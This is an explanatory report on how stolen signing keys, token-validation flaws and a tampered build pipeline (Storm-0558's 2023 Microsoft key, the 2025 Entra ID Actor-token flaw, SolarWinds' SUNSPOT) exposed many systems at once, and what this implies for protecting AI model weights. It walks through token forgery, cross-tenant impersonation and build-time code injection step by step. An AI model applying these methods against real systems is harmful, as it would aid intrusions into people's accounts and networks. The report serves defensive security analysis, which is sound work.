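# Stolen signing keys and credentials that exposed whole cloud fleets, and what they imply for AI model weights

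## How one secret can open many systems

A credential is anything a computer system accepts as proof of identity, such as a password or a cryptographic key. Most credentials open one account, but a few open many because separate systems rely on the same one. Several of the most serious intrusions of recent years relied on a credential of this kind. In 2023, a group that investigators tie to the Chinese state used one key stolen from Microsoft to enter the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the report of a US government inquiry. The SolarWinds compromise of 2020 and the Codecov compromise of 2021 went through systems that deliver software to thousands of customers. Other thieves have targeted platforms where companies store the credentials to their own accounts.

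Companies that run large AI models have reason to study these cases. A model consists of learned numbers, called weights, and many servers hold copies of them at once. Those servers may rely on a shared key or software supplier, much as the mailboxes did. How far one theft could spread depends on how computers come to trust one another.

### A sign-in, step by step

Large online services separate checking who users are from serving them. An identity provider confirms who a user is and issues a token, a short signed statement of who the user is and what they may do. Other services accept the token instead of a password. The provider signs tokens with a private key, called the signing key. The matching public key, generated with it, can only check signatures, so Microsoft's identity platform documentation describes publishing it openly.

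Suppose that Maria, who works for a shipping firm, wants to read her mail. (The names and values here are invented, and the steps a little simplified.)

1. Maria's browser asks the mail server for her inbox. It has no token to present, so the server redirects it to the identity provider.
2. Maria types her password and a code from her phone. The identity provider compares them with its records.
3. The identity provider writes a token in Maria's name, computes a signature over the text with its signing key, and sends both to her browser.
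4. The browser presents the token to the mail server.
5. The mail server reads from the token's header which key signed it, picks the matching public key from a list that it downloaded earlier, and checks the signature. It then reads the fields and opens the mailbox.

In the last step, the mail server needs only a reasonably fresh list of public keys and does not contact the identity provider. Microsoft suggests checking the list for changes about every 24 hours. Ducklin, in *Microsoft hit by Storm season*, points out that this is convenient because an identity provider can serve many networks without sharing, and constantly updating, a list of every valid token. The alternative is what engineers call stateful tokens. The provider records each token it issues in a database, and a service looks the token up before accepting it. The extra lookup catches tokens the provider never issued, but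 the Cyber Safety Review Board notes that the method does not work for outside services that rely on a cloud company's identity provider.

Maria's token might contain the following fields. *JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015), the standard for the most common token format, defines the short names for issuer, audience, subject and expiry. Microsoft added the tenant field. A tenant is one customer's separate share of a cloud service, in this case the shipping firm's.

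| Field | Invented value | What the mail server does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (iss) | login.example | Checks that it trusts this identity provider |
| Audience (aud) | mail.example | Rejects the token if it names some other service |
| Subject (sub) | maria | Decides whose mailbox to open |
| Tenant (tid) | shipping-firm | Decides which customer's share to look in |
| Expiry (exp) | 14:15 today | Rejects the token from this moment on |

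The standard makes all four of its fields optional, and each application's developers decide which ones a valid token must contain. How well a service checks the tokens it receives therefore depends largely on how careful its developers were.

The signature stops Maria from changing "maria" to the name of her chief executive. One widely used method, RSA, relies on arithmetic with remainders. In a small example, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. The identity provider converts the token's text to a number, say 4. It raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The mail server raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. That matches the number for the text, so the server accepts the token. If Maria edits the name, the text converts to a different number, say 5, but the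 old signature still gives 4, so the server rejects the token. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, and at that size nobody knows a practical way to work out the private number from the public pair.

### What a thief gains from the signing key

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one whose holder need not prove possession of a cryptographic key. Ducklin compares signing in to showing a passport at the check-in desk, and the token to the boarding card received in return. A thief who copies Maria's token can read her mail until the token expires. Microsoft gives most access tokens a random lifetime of between 60 and 90 minutes by default, though some configurations allow more than a day.

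A thief with the signing key has, in Ducklin's terms, the machine that prints the boarding cards. In the toy example, the thief knows that the key is 7. The altered token reduces to 5, and 5 to the power 7 is 78,125, which leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 33, so the forged signature is 14. The mail server raises 14 to the power 3 to get 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. That matches the token, so the server accepts the forgery. Inspecting the signature more closely would not expose it, because the thief did the same arithmetic as the identity provider. The thief can also impersonate users other than Maria by changing the name in the subject field, and can set any expiry date unless the mail server imposes its own limit.

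This is why changing passwords does not help. The identity provider checks the password in step 2, but the thief starts at step 4 with a finished token. The thief avoids the code from Maria's phone for the same reason. *Forge Web Credentials*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' techniques, distinguishes forged tokens, which the intruder creates, from stolen ones, and warns that forged tokens may bypass multi-factor checks. A password change does not even cancel all genuine tokens. It cancels some of the longer-lived refresh tokens, which a user's software uses to obtain new access tokens, but Microsoft's table shows that others remain valid. Access tokens for Microsoft 365 cannot be revoked and stay valid until they expire, as CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency, explains. Expiry does not stop a forger, who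 can sign a new token.

Ending trust in the stolen key does help. The identity provider removes the public half from its list, and each service stops accepting the forgeries once it drops its stored copy. Microsoft replaces its signing keys periodically and can do so immediately in an emergency. But someone must first suspect that the key has been stolen, which is hard when forged tokens look legitimate. Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era* cites Ryan Galluzzo of NIST, the US standards agency, as saying that a compromised signing key makes attacks much harder to detect and deal with.

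### How far one key reaches

The reach of a stolen secret is the set of systems and data it can open. A signing key's reach depends on which services accept the matching public key and what limits those services enforce on the tokens they receive.

The number of systems that one stolen key can open varies widely. NSA's *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020) describes organisations that run an identity provider on their own premises and also use it to sign in to cloud services. Someone who steals the provider's signing key can impersonate anyone in that organisation, but not people in other organisations, which trust different keys. The Board reports that Oracle requires every tenant of its cloud to have its own key pair for signing requests. Microsoft, by contrast, had a single key that signed tokens for all of its consumer accounts.

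Limits on a key work only if the receiving service enforces them. Microsoft's guidance for application developers includes a sample list of three public keys, each labeled with the issuer entitled to use it. Two of the labels match any company's tenant, and the third matches only personal accounts. An application has to check a token's signature and also compare the key's label with the issuer and tenant in the token. If programmers leave out that comparison, the signature still passes, and a key meant for personal accounts opens company accounts too. In 2023, a failure to distinguish consumer keys from company keys let thieves into government mail. The owner of a key therefore can't rely on a design document to know which systems it opens, because a mistake in another team's software may have added to them.

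### Pipelines and stores of credentials

An intruder can also reach many customers without forging anyone's identity, by taking control of a build pipeline, the set of automated systems that compile, test, sign and release software. The intruder can add code to the product before the pipeline signs it. Customers' machines check the signature, which is genuine, and install the update. The intruder's code then runs inside each customer's network with whatever rights the product has there.

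The reach of a tampered release depends on how many customers install it before somebody notices, and on what the product can do once installed. A tool that administers every server in a company is far more useful to an attacker than a photo editor. A customer who puts off the update escapes, whereas a token forged with a stolen signing key works against a mailbox whether or not its owner does anything.

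Pipelines also attract intruders because a pipeline often holds credentials for the other systems it uses, such as the one that stores the source code or the account that publishes releases. Code that runs inside a pipeline, even briefly, may be able to copy these credentials. Many companies use the same testing and scanning tools, so one tampered tool can run inside all of their pipelines. The intruder then collects a different set of credentials from each company and can get into any system those credentials open.

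Some businesses hold other people's credentials. A scheduling service needs access to its customers' calendars, and a backup service needs access to their files. Each customer hands over a token or a key, and the service keeps them all in one store. Anyone who copies the store can act as the service towards every customer in it. The thief gets only the permissions those customers have granted, whereas the holder of a signing key can invent new users. If a hypothetical platform had 300 customers, of whom 200 granted read access to one folder each and 100 handed over an administrator's key to their whole cloud account, one theft would expose 200 folders and 100 entire cloud accounts. Each customer can limit its loss in advance by granting fewer permissions. It can often cancel its credential without waiting for the platform, but only once it knows about the theft.

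If the platform encrypts all 300 credentials under one key, a thief who copies only the encrypted file can't read them, but a thief who also steals the key can decrypt all 300.

### Fifty doors

Engineers call it a common-mode failure when machines that should fail separately fail together, as when two backup pumps lose the power supply they share. In a common-mode compromise, the security equivalent, a single theft or failure exposes many systems at once because they depend on the same thing.

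If one master key opens fifty doors, a thief can enter every room after a single theft, rather than fifty thefts that each risk getting caught. An owner who finds the key missing must change all fifty locks instead of one, while people with every right to enter wait outside. Thicker doors don't stop a thief who has the key. Worse, a thief can copy a digital key and leave the original in place, so nobody notices anything missing. When the Board published its review, Microsoft still did not know how or when the intruders had obtained its key.

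Giving each system its own key does not always limit the damage from a theft. If all the keys are kept in one credential store, an attacker who breaks into it can reach every system. An attacker who compromises a build pipeline that all the systems share can reach them without stealing a key. A single shared key has an advantage, because its owner can guard it closely, while separate keys held by many people give more chances for carelessness. Whether sharing a key makes theft more or less likely is therefore a separate question from how much a theft exposes.

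### Why one model sits at many sites

Model weights are the numbers, many billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts until an AI model performs well. The program that runs the model is comparatively ordinary, so anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. A provider that serves the public cannot keep the weights in one place. Each reply is computed from the weights, so every group of chips that serves users needs a copy in its own memory. One group can handle only so many requests at a time, so providers add more as demand grows, in whichever data centres have spare chips and electricity. They also spread the groups across several regions to shorten the delay for distant users, to keep the service running when one site fails, and in some cases to meet customers' demands that their data stay in a particular country. Together, the servers that hold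 copies of the same weights across these sites form a weight-serving fleet.

Breaking into many systems gains a thief less when they all hold the same data. Each additional mailbox yields another person's mail, but one complete copy of a model's weights gives the thief the whole model, and further copies add nothing.

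## The stolen Microsoft signing key of 2023

On 15 June 2023, security staff at the US State Department noticed unusual access to the department's mail and alerted Microsoft the next day. Microsoft's investigators first assumed that someone had stolen passwords or tokens from the department's devices. On 26 June they discovered that the intruders were forging tokens with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. Microsoft had meant to retire the key two years earlier, and the key should never have worked on a government mailbox. The Cyber Safety Review Board attributes the intrusion to a series of decisions and oversights at Microsoft, though it grants that any one of them might be understandable by itself.

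Microsoft first called the intruders Storm-0558 and now calls them Antique Typhoon. Its *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023) describes a group that works Monday to Friday during Chinese office hours and usually targets diplomats, legislators and people connected with Taiwan or the Uyghurs. Microsoft concluded with moderate confidence that the group operated from China.

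### A key past its retirement date

Microsoft runs two identity providers. The older one dates back more than twenty years and serves personal accounts, such as Hotmail and Outlook.com addresses. The newer one, Entra ID (formerly Azure Active Directory), serves companies, governments and other organisations. The older provider signs tokens with consumer keys and the newer one with enterprise keys, and neither kind of key should work in place of the other.

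Microsoft's software rotated enterprise keys automatically, replacing old keys with new ones, but staff rotated consumer keys by hand and seldom did so. Manual rotation is delicate because withdrawing a public key too early locks out everyone whose token depends on it. In 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process, Microsoft stopped rotating consumer keys altogether. It had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, but unexpected difficulties in strengthening the consumer key systems delayed the removal. Microsoft intended to use the automatic enterprise system for consumer keys too, but had not done so by 2023. It also had no automatic alert for old consumer keys still in service.

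*Compromised Microsoft Key*, by the cloud security company Wiz, traces the key's dates by comparing archived copies of Microsoft's public-key lists. One key had been listed since at least 2016 and disappeared between 27 June and 5 July 2023. Its certificate's fingerprint matched the one Microsoft had published for the stolen key. The certificate was valid from 5 April 2016 to 4 April 2021, so it had expired more than two years before the intruders used the key against the State Department. Microsoft described the key as inactive, but the key's public half was still on the list, so other services kept accepting its signatures.

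The Board argues that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept up manual rotation, finished automating it or set up alerts for ageing keys. The alerts seem the weakest of these remedies, because someone would still have had to rotate the key manually, which Microsoft had just stopped doing.

### One list for two kinds of key

Even a consumer key overdue for retirement should have given access only to consumer accounts. This limit was easy to enforce as long as Microsoft published consumer and enterprise public keys in separate lists. A service for organisations downloaded the enterprise list and rejected tokens signed with a consumer key, because that key was not on the list.

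Customers, however, wanted applications that accepted both kinds of account. In September 2018, according to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the company began publishing both sets of keys at one shared address. Only the label on each key then distinguished the two sets, so applications had to compare it with the token's issuer and tenant. Microsoft documented this requirement but did not add the comparison to the libraries it gave developers for checking signatures. Wiz points out that the label is Microsoft's own extension to OpenID, the sign-in standard the system uses. A programmer who knew the standard well could therefore still leave out the comparison.

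The developers of Microsoft's mail system moved to the combined list in 2022. They assumed that the library performed the whole check, so they left out the part they needed to add themselves.

Suppose a thief with the stolen consumer key wants to read Maria's mail at the shipping firm. The thief writes a token that names the firm as tenant and Maria as subject, and signs it with the key. Before the switch, the mail server looks for the key on the enterprise list, doesn't find it and rejects the token. After the switch, the server finds the key on the combined list and verifies the signature. It never checks whether a key labeled for personal accounts can sign a token for a company, so it opens the mailbox.

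An attacker without the key could not have used the flaw. Anyone can open a personal account and receive a genuine token signed with a consumer key, but that token identifies only its owner and the tenant for personal accounts, and altering it invalidates the signature. If the mail system had made the comparison, a thief with the key could have reached only personal accounts. The Board concludes that the State and Commerce departments, and every other enterprise customer, would then have escaped. The private mailboxes of the departments' officials would still have been exposed.

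Microsoft does not know when the group discovered that a consumer key worked on enterprise mail. It suggested to the Board that the group might have found out by trial and error, using test tenants. Wiz's *Storm-0558 Update* suggests that the group could instead have read the library's public source code, seen that the comparison was missing, and guessed that some developers would forget to add it.

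The group used a forged token to sign in to Outlook Web Access, the browser version of Microsoft's mail service for organisations. An interface behind it then issued the group an access token for the mailbox. According to Microsoft, a design flaw let the group get a new token later by presenting the old one to the same interface. The group's scripts used these tokens to download messages, attachments and whole conversations.

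### What the group took

The key and the validation flaw together let the group get full access to essentially any account in Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service for organisations worldwide. The group entered mailboxes at 22 organisations, as well as 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. Outside the United States, the group reached four government bodies, four educational institutions and three private companies or similar organisations. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Board's chronology accounts for 13 mailboxes there. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

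Microsoft initially reported a higher count. Its first post on the intrusion, on 11 July 2023, said the group had gained access to mail at approximately 25 organisations (Microsoft, 2023), and it repeated the number three days later. Neither Microsoft nor the Board explains the difference. The Board's figure of 22 is probably better, because it came from later briefings by Microsoft, while the earlier number was an approximation from the first weeks of the inquiry.

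Microsoft believes that the group limited its targets, weighing the information it wanted against the chance of getting caught. The Board adds that the group probably prioritized valuable and urgent targets. The first State Department victims identified were helping to prepare the Secretary of State's visit to Beijing that June. Because the group chose whose email to read, the number of victims is a poor guide to how much the key could open.

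### Microsoft's changing account of the theft

Microsoft has changed its account of how the group got the key. In June 2023 its investigators drew up 46 hypotheses and assigned teams to pursue them. Some were unlikely, such as that the group had a quantum computer able to break public-key cryptography, or that an insider had stolen the key while Microsoft was creating it. For each hypothesis, a team tried to prove how the theft had occurred, that it could not happen the same way again, and that Microsoft would detect it if it did.

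On 6 September 2023 Microsoft announced that it had completed its technical investigation, and published a detailed explanation:

1. In April 2021 the system that signed consumer tokens crashed. The crash produced a crash dump, a copy of the program's memory that engineers use to find the fault.
2. The dump should have left out sensitive material. A race condition, a bug that shows up only when operations happen in an unlucky order, allowed the signing key to remain in it.
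3. Staff moved the dump from Microsoft's isolated production network to a debugging environment on the corporate network, which connects to the internet. Software that scans for stray credentials missed the key.
4. Storm-0558 later took over the corporate account of an engineer who could enter the debugging environment.

Microsoft no longer had logs that could show the group copying the dump, but it called this the most probable way the group got the key. By this account, the system crashed a month after the old key's planned retirement date, with the key still in its memory.

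Microsoft had not found a crash dump with the key in it. It told the Board in November 2023 that it had realised soon after publishing the post that it was inaccurate. It left the post uncorrected for months and described the errors to the Board as "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers were using the post to judge their own risk. Microsoft added a correction above the original text on 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

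In the correction, Microsoft acknowledged that it had not found the dump. It also said that the race condition had affected whether a dump could leave the secure signing environment, not whether the key could be in one. The original post had described moving the dump as consistent with standard procedure, but Microsoft clarified that it meant only that its rules at the time did not prohibit the move. Microsoft kept as its leading hypothesis a looser version of the story, in which operational errors let key material out of the secure environment and the group then reached it in the debugging environment through an engineer's compromised account.

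The Board dated its review eight days after the correction, and the Department of Homeland Security published it on 2 April 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*. The Board found that Microsoft still could not explain the theft, and had produced no evidence that the key was in a crash dump or that anyone had moved it improperly. It also reported that Microsoft had come to consider the crash dump theory no more likely than others. That is hard to reconcile with a "leading hypothesis", unless Microsoft thought the key had reached the debugging environment in some other form.

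The Board considers the loss of a key far more serious when the owner cannot explain how it happened. A company that does not know how a thief got in cannot tell whether it has blocked that route. The Board also considers it unresolved whether the group obtained other keys or sensitive data. Microsoft said in its July 2023 post that it had no indication that the group had used any other key.

Wiz calculated from Microsoft's September account that the group might have held the key for more than two years before anyone noticed. If so, the group stole the key before it could open enterprise mail. The key gained that access only in 2022, through an unrelated software change that moved the mail system to the combined list. Wiz asks whether the group might already have been exploiting the same omission in other applications.

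### The intrusion of 2021 and two older thefts

The best-supported part of Microsoft's hypothesis is that Storm-0558 was inside Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021. Microsoft had completed its purchase of Affirmed Networks, a company that worked on 5G and other network technology, in April 2020. Microsoft believes the group had compromised an Affirmed engineer's device before the purchase. Microsoft then gave the engineer corporate credentials, and the compromised device could connect to its network. The group captured one of the engineer's authentication tokens and used it to authenticate as the engineer.

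Once inside, the group opened documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service. Microsoft judged that the group was looking for material about identity systems and the management of Azure, the company's cloud platform.

Microsoft connects the two intrusions mainly because it knows of no other time the group entered its network. This is weak evidence, since the group could have entered at other times without being detected. The group's interest in identity documents is stronger evidence because it shows that the intruders were looking for this kind of secret, though it doesn't show that they found one. Microsoft acknowledged to the Board that it had no direct evidence of a link. It also found no evidence that a malicious insider took part in the 2023 intrusion.

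The group may have had a long history of stealing login secrets. After Microsoft disclosed the intrusion, Google's Threat Analysis Group linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the intruders behind Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies. According to the Board, those intruders tried to find out where companies kept the source code for account logins, which engineers wrote it, and where companies managed the keys for login cookies, the data that keeps a browser signed in.

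Google's analysts made the same link to the 2011 theft from the security company RSA. RSA sold SecurID, a login system in which users type a password and a changing code shown on a small device. The device computes the code from a secret key, and the intruders stole such keys. Tens of millions of people used SecurID at the time, so a theft from one supplier weakened the logins of a great many organisations, much as the theft from Microsoft later did.

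A link through "at least one entity" does not show that the same people carried out all three operations. The Board does not identify the entity, and Microsoft maintains that Storm-0558 is a distinct group, though it was comparing it with other Chinese groups it tracks. The earlier operations still matter in judging Microsoft's conduct, whoever was responsible, because cloud companies knew by 2011 that capable intruders were hunting for the secrets behind login systems. The Board found that all the other major providers had worked to address this danger in the design of their systems, and that Microsoft had not given it enough priority.

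### How many other applications trusted the key

Microsoft reported in July 2023 that it had seen forged tokens in only two services, Outlook.com and Outlook Web Access. Ten days after the first disclosure, Wiz argued that the key could have given access to far more services. Its researchers had checked which public-key lists included the stolen key and which types of application relied on those lists. Their results apply only to applications that use version 2.0 of Microsoft's sign-in protocol, since version 1.0 did not rely on the key.

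| Accounts that the application accepts | Could a thief use the stolen key, according to Wiz? |
|---|---|
| Personal accounts only | Yes, to impersonate personal users |
| Personal accounts and those of any organisation | Yes, to impersonate personal users, and organisational users too if the developers had left out the issuer comparison |
| Accounts of any organisation, but no personal ones | Only if the developers had set the application to use the combined list |
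| Accounts of one organisation | No |

The services that accepted personal accounts included Microsoft's own SharePoint, Teams and OneDrive, as well as outside companies' websites with a "login with Microsoft" button. Wiz put the number of potentially vulnerable applications in the millions. It also compared the stolen key with the kind a website uses to prove its identity to browsers. Someone who stole Google's website key would still have to trick people into connecting to a fake Google server, while a thief with an identity provider's signing key can go straight to a mailbox or file store.

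Microsoft told The Record that many of Wiz's claims were "speculative and not evidence-based". A spokesperson told CyberScoop that they were "hypothetical attack scenarios" that the company had not observed in practice. CyberScoop noted that Microsoft engineers had vetted Wiz's report, and that Wiz had thanked them in it for help with accuracy. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft denies Chinese hackers could have cracked its cloud services too*, Microsoft also said that nobody had used the technique to reach further accounts after the company invalidated the key. But Wiz was asking what the group could have done before then.

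Much of the disagreement comes from not separating the key's possible uses from its known ones. Wiz did not claim to have found intrusions into Teams or OneDrive, and Microsoft's statements did not show that those services would have rejected the key. The Board largely agreed with Wiz about what was possible. It found that the group could have used the key against other Microsoft applications, and against outside companies' applications that relied on Microsoft's identity provider. Some of these were exposed because their developers had meant to accept consumer accounts, and others because their developers had failed to check tokens properly.

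No evidence has emerged that the group used the key on services other than Exchange Online. Microsoft told the Board it was confident that the intrusion went no further, based on extensive log analysis and on tracking the group directly. But a thief can forge tokens without contacting Microsoft, and Wiz warned that most application owners kept too little information to recognise forged tokens afterwards. We can therefore conclude little about applications whose owners had no suitable logs.

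### The Entra ID flaw of 2025

After the intrusion, Microsoft corrected its libraries, and in November 2023 it announced a company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative. Practical 365 points out that another failure to compare two fields in a token persisted despite that programme. This flaw was more dangerous in one respect, because an attacker would not have needed to steal a key to exploit it.

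In September 2025, the Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema described the flaw in *One Token to rule them all*. He found that some Microsoft services used undocumented credentials, called Actor tokens, to talk to each other on behalf of users. When the mail system needed to act for a user in another service, it obtained an Actor token signed by Microsoft's identity provider and placed it inside a second token that named the user. The second token was unsigned, so anyone who held the Actor token could write any user's identifier in it. Anyone with administrative control of a tenant could add a credential for the mail application and request an Actor token for that tenant.

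An attacker with a tenant called "lab" could then have attacked the shipping firm as follows. (The names are again invented.)

1. The attacker requests an Actor token. Microsoft signs it, and it names "lab" as its tenant.
2. The attacker writes an outer token that names the shipping firm as tenant and Maria as user, and places the Actor token inside.
3. The attacker sends both to the Azure AD Graph API, an older interface through which software reads and changes an organisation's accounts. It accepts the genuine Actor token without checking that its tenant matches the one in the outer token.
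4. As Maria, the attacker looks up the firm's Global Admins, the administrators with full control of its tenant. The attacker then writes a new outer token in the name of one of them.

The attacker could now create accounts, grant them any permission, and use them to enter the firm's mail, files and cloud servers. The same Actor token worked for any tenant and remained valid for 24 hours, and nobody could revoke it.

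The attacker needed the victim's tenant identifier, which is public, and the user's internal number, called a netId, which is not. Microsoft issued netIds in sequence, and Mollema estimated that an attacker could guess a valid one within minutes or hours. Guest accounts offered a faster method, because when a company invites an outsider to share its files, its tenant stores the guest's netId from their home organisation. An attacker could read that number, impersonate the guest in their home tenant, collect the netIds of guests there, and repeat the process. Mollema calculated that this would take two requests per tenant, and that one Actor token would be enough to gather, within minutes, the information needed to compromise most of the world's tenants. He tested the individual steps only in tenants he was allowed to use, so the speed of the full chain is an estimate.

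Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft had a fix in place worldwide three days later. On 4 September Microsoft issued the public identifier CVE-2025-55241. According to Mollema, Microsoft's internal records showed no sign of abuse. Sources disagree on the flaw's severity score, which is out of ten. The Stack gives 9, while the Cloud Security Alliance lists both 9.0 and 10.0 and attributes the 10.0 partly to Microsoft's own entry.

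In 2023 the mail system accepted a signature from a key that had no authority over the tenant in the token. In Mollema's 2025 attack, the right key signed the token, but the signed part concerned a different tenant and the interface did not check for this. Tighter protection of Microsoft's signing keys would not have stopped his attack, because Microsoft itself signed the token he used.

Mollema thought that government customers on Microsoft's separate national clouds were probably safe from an attack launched in the public cloud. These clouds use their own signing keys, so they should reject an Actor token from the public cloud even if their software skips the tenant comparison. He could not test this because he had no access to a national cloud. Microsoft's consumer and enterprise systems also had separate signing keys in 2023, but the mail system accepted both kinds from a single list.

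## The SolarWinds update and the forged sign-ins that followed

Storm-0558 forged tokens with a key that belonged to Microsoft, so it could read a department's mail without breaking into the department's network. Three years earlier, another group had forged tokens with its victims' own keys, which required entering each victim's network first. It entered many of them through an update to Orion, software for monitoring and managing networks made by the Texas company SolarWinds. The update installed a backdoor, or hidden way in, on thousands of networks at once. The intruders forged sign-ins later, at far fewer organisations, and had to prepare them separately at each one.

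The US government attributes the campaign to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to CISA's alert *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies, Critical Infrastructure, and Private Sector Organizations*, which the agency revised until April 2021. Fox (2021) reported in *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies* that the Russian government denied involvement.

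### Code added during the build

SolarWinds kept Orion's source code in a central repository, and a build server compiled it into the files that customers install. The intruders tampered with the code on the build server and left the repository alone. SolarWinds' *Form 8-K* (2020), a notice to investors dated one day after the company warned its customers, reported that the compromise was in the build system, and later investigation confirmed it.

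SolarWinds never established how the intruders first got in. After about five months of investigation, it thought the most likely explanations were an unknown flaw in another company's product, guessed passwords, or a deceptive message to an employee. In January 2021, SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* dated the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019, but the company later found that the intruders had been inside since at least January 2019. GAO's *Cybersecurity*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, also dates the breach to January 2019, citing SolarWinds' chief executive.

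The intruders used the time to study the company. They read staff email and moved files that SolarWinds believes contained source code, though it could not determine what was in them. In October 2019 they tested whether they could add code to an Orion release. Microsoft's *Customer Guidance on Recent Nation-State Cyber Attacks* lists two Orion files from that month with an extra block of code that did nothing malicious, which fits a rehearsal. The intruders added the working backdoor from 20 February 2020, and customers could download it from late March to early June.

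The tool that inserted the backdoor is called SUNSPOT. CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped SolarWinds investigate, took the tool apart. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes how it worked:

1. Every second, SUNSPOT checked the server's running programs for MsBuild.exe, a Microsoft tool that compiles software.
2. When it found one, it read from the server's memory which project the tool was compiling. It continued only if the project was Orion.
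3. It computed a hash, a short fingerprint, of one Orion source file. It compared this with a stored value to make sure that the intruders' replacement would fit.
4. It saved a copy of the original file and put a version with the backdoor in its place. The compiler read the altered file and built the backdoor into Orion.
5. It waited for the compiler to finish, restored the original file and deleted the spare copy.

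A developer who read the source code before or after a build would have found nothing wrong. The intruders worried most about a failed build, because developers would have looked for the cause. The check in step 3 made a failure less likely. The intruders also wrapped their code in instructions that suppress compiler warnings, so that nothing odd would appear in the build's records. They built in a way to stop SUNSPOT that let it finish any replacement already under way, because a half-altered file could have broken the build.

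SUNSPOT could replace several files, but the copy CrowdStrike analysed replaced only one. SolarWinds did not find the backdoor in any of its more than 70 other products.

### What the signature on the update proved

Software companies sign their releases much as identity providers sign tokens. The public key comes in a certificate that names the company. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not what happened to the file before it was signed.

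According to CISA, SolarWinds signed the backdoored file with its own legitimate certificate. Suppose, using the toy numbers from the sign-in example, that the clean update converts to 4 and the tampered one to 5. The Orion intruders only had to get the 5 into SolarWinds' own signing system, which then produced the valid signature, 14. Locking the key inside a device that never releases it would not have helped, because the intruders did not need a copy.

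Customers also could not use the signature to tell good releases from bad ones. A reader commented on a post by Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at the security training college SANS.edu, that the files in a copy of Orion 2020.2.1 Hotfix 1 carried the same signer's fingerprint as the backdoored file. That version is not on CISA's list of affected releases. One reader's check is weak evidence, but the result is unsurprising if a company signs successive releases with the same certificate. Microsoft removed the certificate from its trusted list, which presumably cast doubt on clean releases too. It published hashes of the individual bad files to identify them.

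CISA's instructions for rebuilding Orion after the intrusion recommend installing every update within 48 hours of its release. A customer who followed that rule in the spring of 2020 would have installed the backdoor within days. The advice is still reasonable if, as seems likely, intruders exploit old flaws in unpatched software far more often than they tamper with a supplier's builds.

A supplier can catch this kind of tampering by compiling the same source code more than once and comparing the results. SolarWinds now does this in three separate environments, each with its own user credentials. If SUNSPOT ran in only one of them, that build would differ from the other two. But if an intruder put malicious code in the repository, all three environments would compile it and the results would match.

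### Exposed customers and actual victims

After a customer installed the update, the backdoor stayed dormant for about two weeks. It then gathered information about the system and contacted the intruders, who decided whether to go further, according to GAO. It first made contact by looking up the internet address of a victim-specific name under a domain the intruders controlled. The intruders could do nothing more, or they could reply with the address of another server, from which they could operate the backdoor directly. CISA therefore warned Orion customers that a record of the first contact did not prove the intruders had used the backdoor, so customers had to look for signs of later activity.

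The number of organisations shrinks at each stage:

| Group | Number | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| All SolarWinds customers | More than 300,000 | SolarWinds, December 2020 |
| Orion customers that SolarWinds notified | About 33,000 | SolarWinds, December 2020 |
| Customers that may have had a release with the backdoor | Fewer than 18,000 | SolarWinds, December 2020 |
| Customers hacked through the backdoor | Fewer than 100 | SolarWinds, 2021 |
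| Organisations compromised in the campaign | Nine federal agencies and about 100 companies | White House, February 2021 |

SolarWinds explained that its figure of around 18,000 customers came from its download records. Some of those customers never installed the update, and others installed it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact the intruders. Of the servers that could reach the internet, only a very small proportion showed any activity with the intruders' control server. Many accounts, including *Golden SAML Revisited* (Reiner, 2020), nonetheless count all 18,000 customers as victims.

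SolarWinds based this last finding, and its estimate of fewer than 100 hacked customers, on a sample of address lookups. The company also had an interest in a low number. The White House figure gives the estimate some support, but SolarWinds counted customers hacked through the update, while Anne Neuberger, then the White House's senior cybersecurity official, counted organisations compromised in the whole campaign. GAO repeats SolarWinds' estimate without independently confirming it.

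If SolarWinds is right, the intruders used the backdoor against fewer than one in 180 of the customers that had downloaded it. GAO says the customers they pursued had high intelligence value and included several federal agencies. Exploiting a network also takes skilled people and gives its defenders a chance to notice, so a group interested in espionage had good reason to be selective. A group that wanted to disrupt as many networks as possible might have used the backdoor far more widely. Neuberger similarly said that the potential access far exceeded the known compromises, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

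Some customers had taken the precaution of keeping their servers off the internet, so the intruders could not control them remotely even with the backdoor installed. CISA later told organisations to block Orion's internet traffic before putting a cleaned system back into service. Other customers had servers that could reach the internet and were spared only because the intruders ignored them.

The intruders removed their code from SolarWinds' build environment in June 2020, so later releases were clean. A customer who installed one removed the backdoor without knowing it had been there. But SolarWinds told investors that the server might already have been compromised by then. Updating also could not undo the theft of anything the intruders had copied from the network, such as a signing key.

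The victims included technology companies, and Neuberger warned that intruders could use those companies' products to enter more networks. Fox reported her warning in February 2021, while the investigation was still under way. The damage could therefore have spread beyond the roughly 100 companies counted by then.

### Forging sign-ins with the victim's own key

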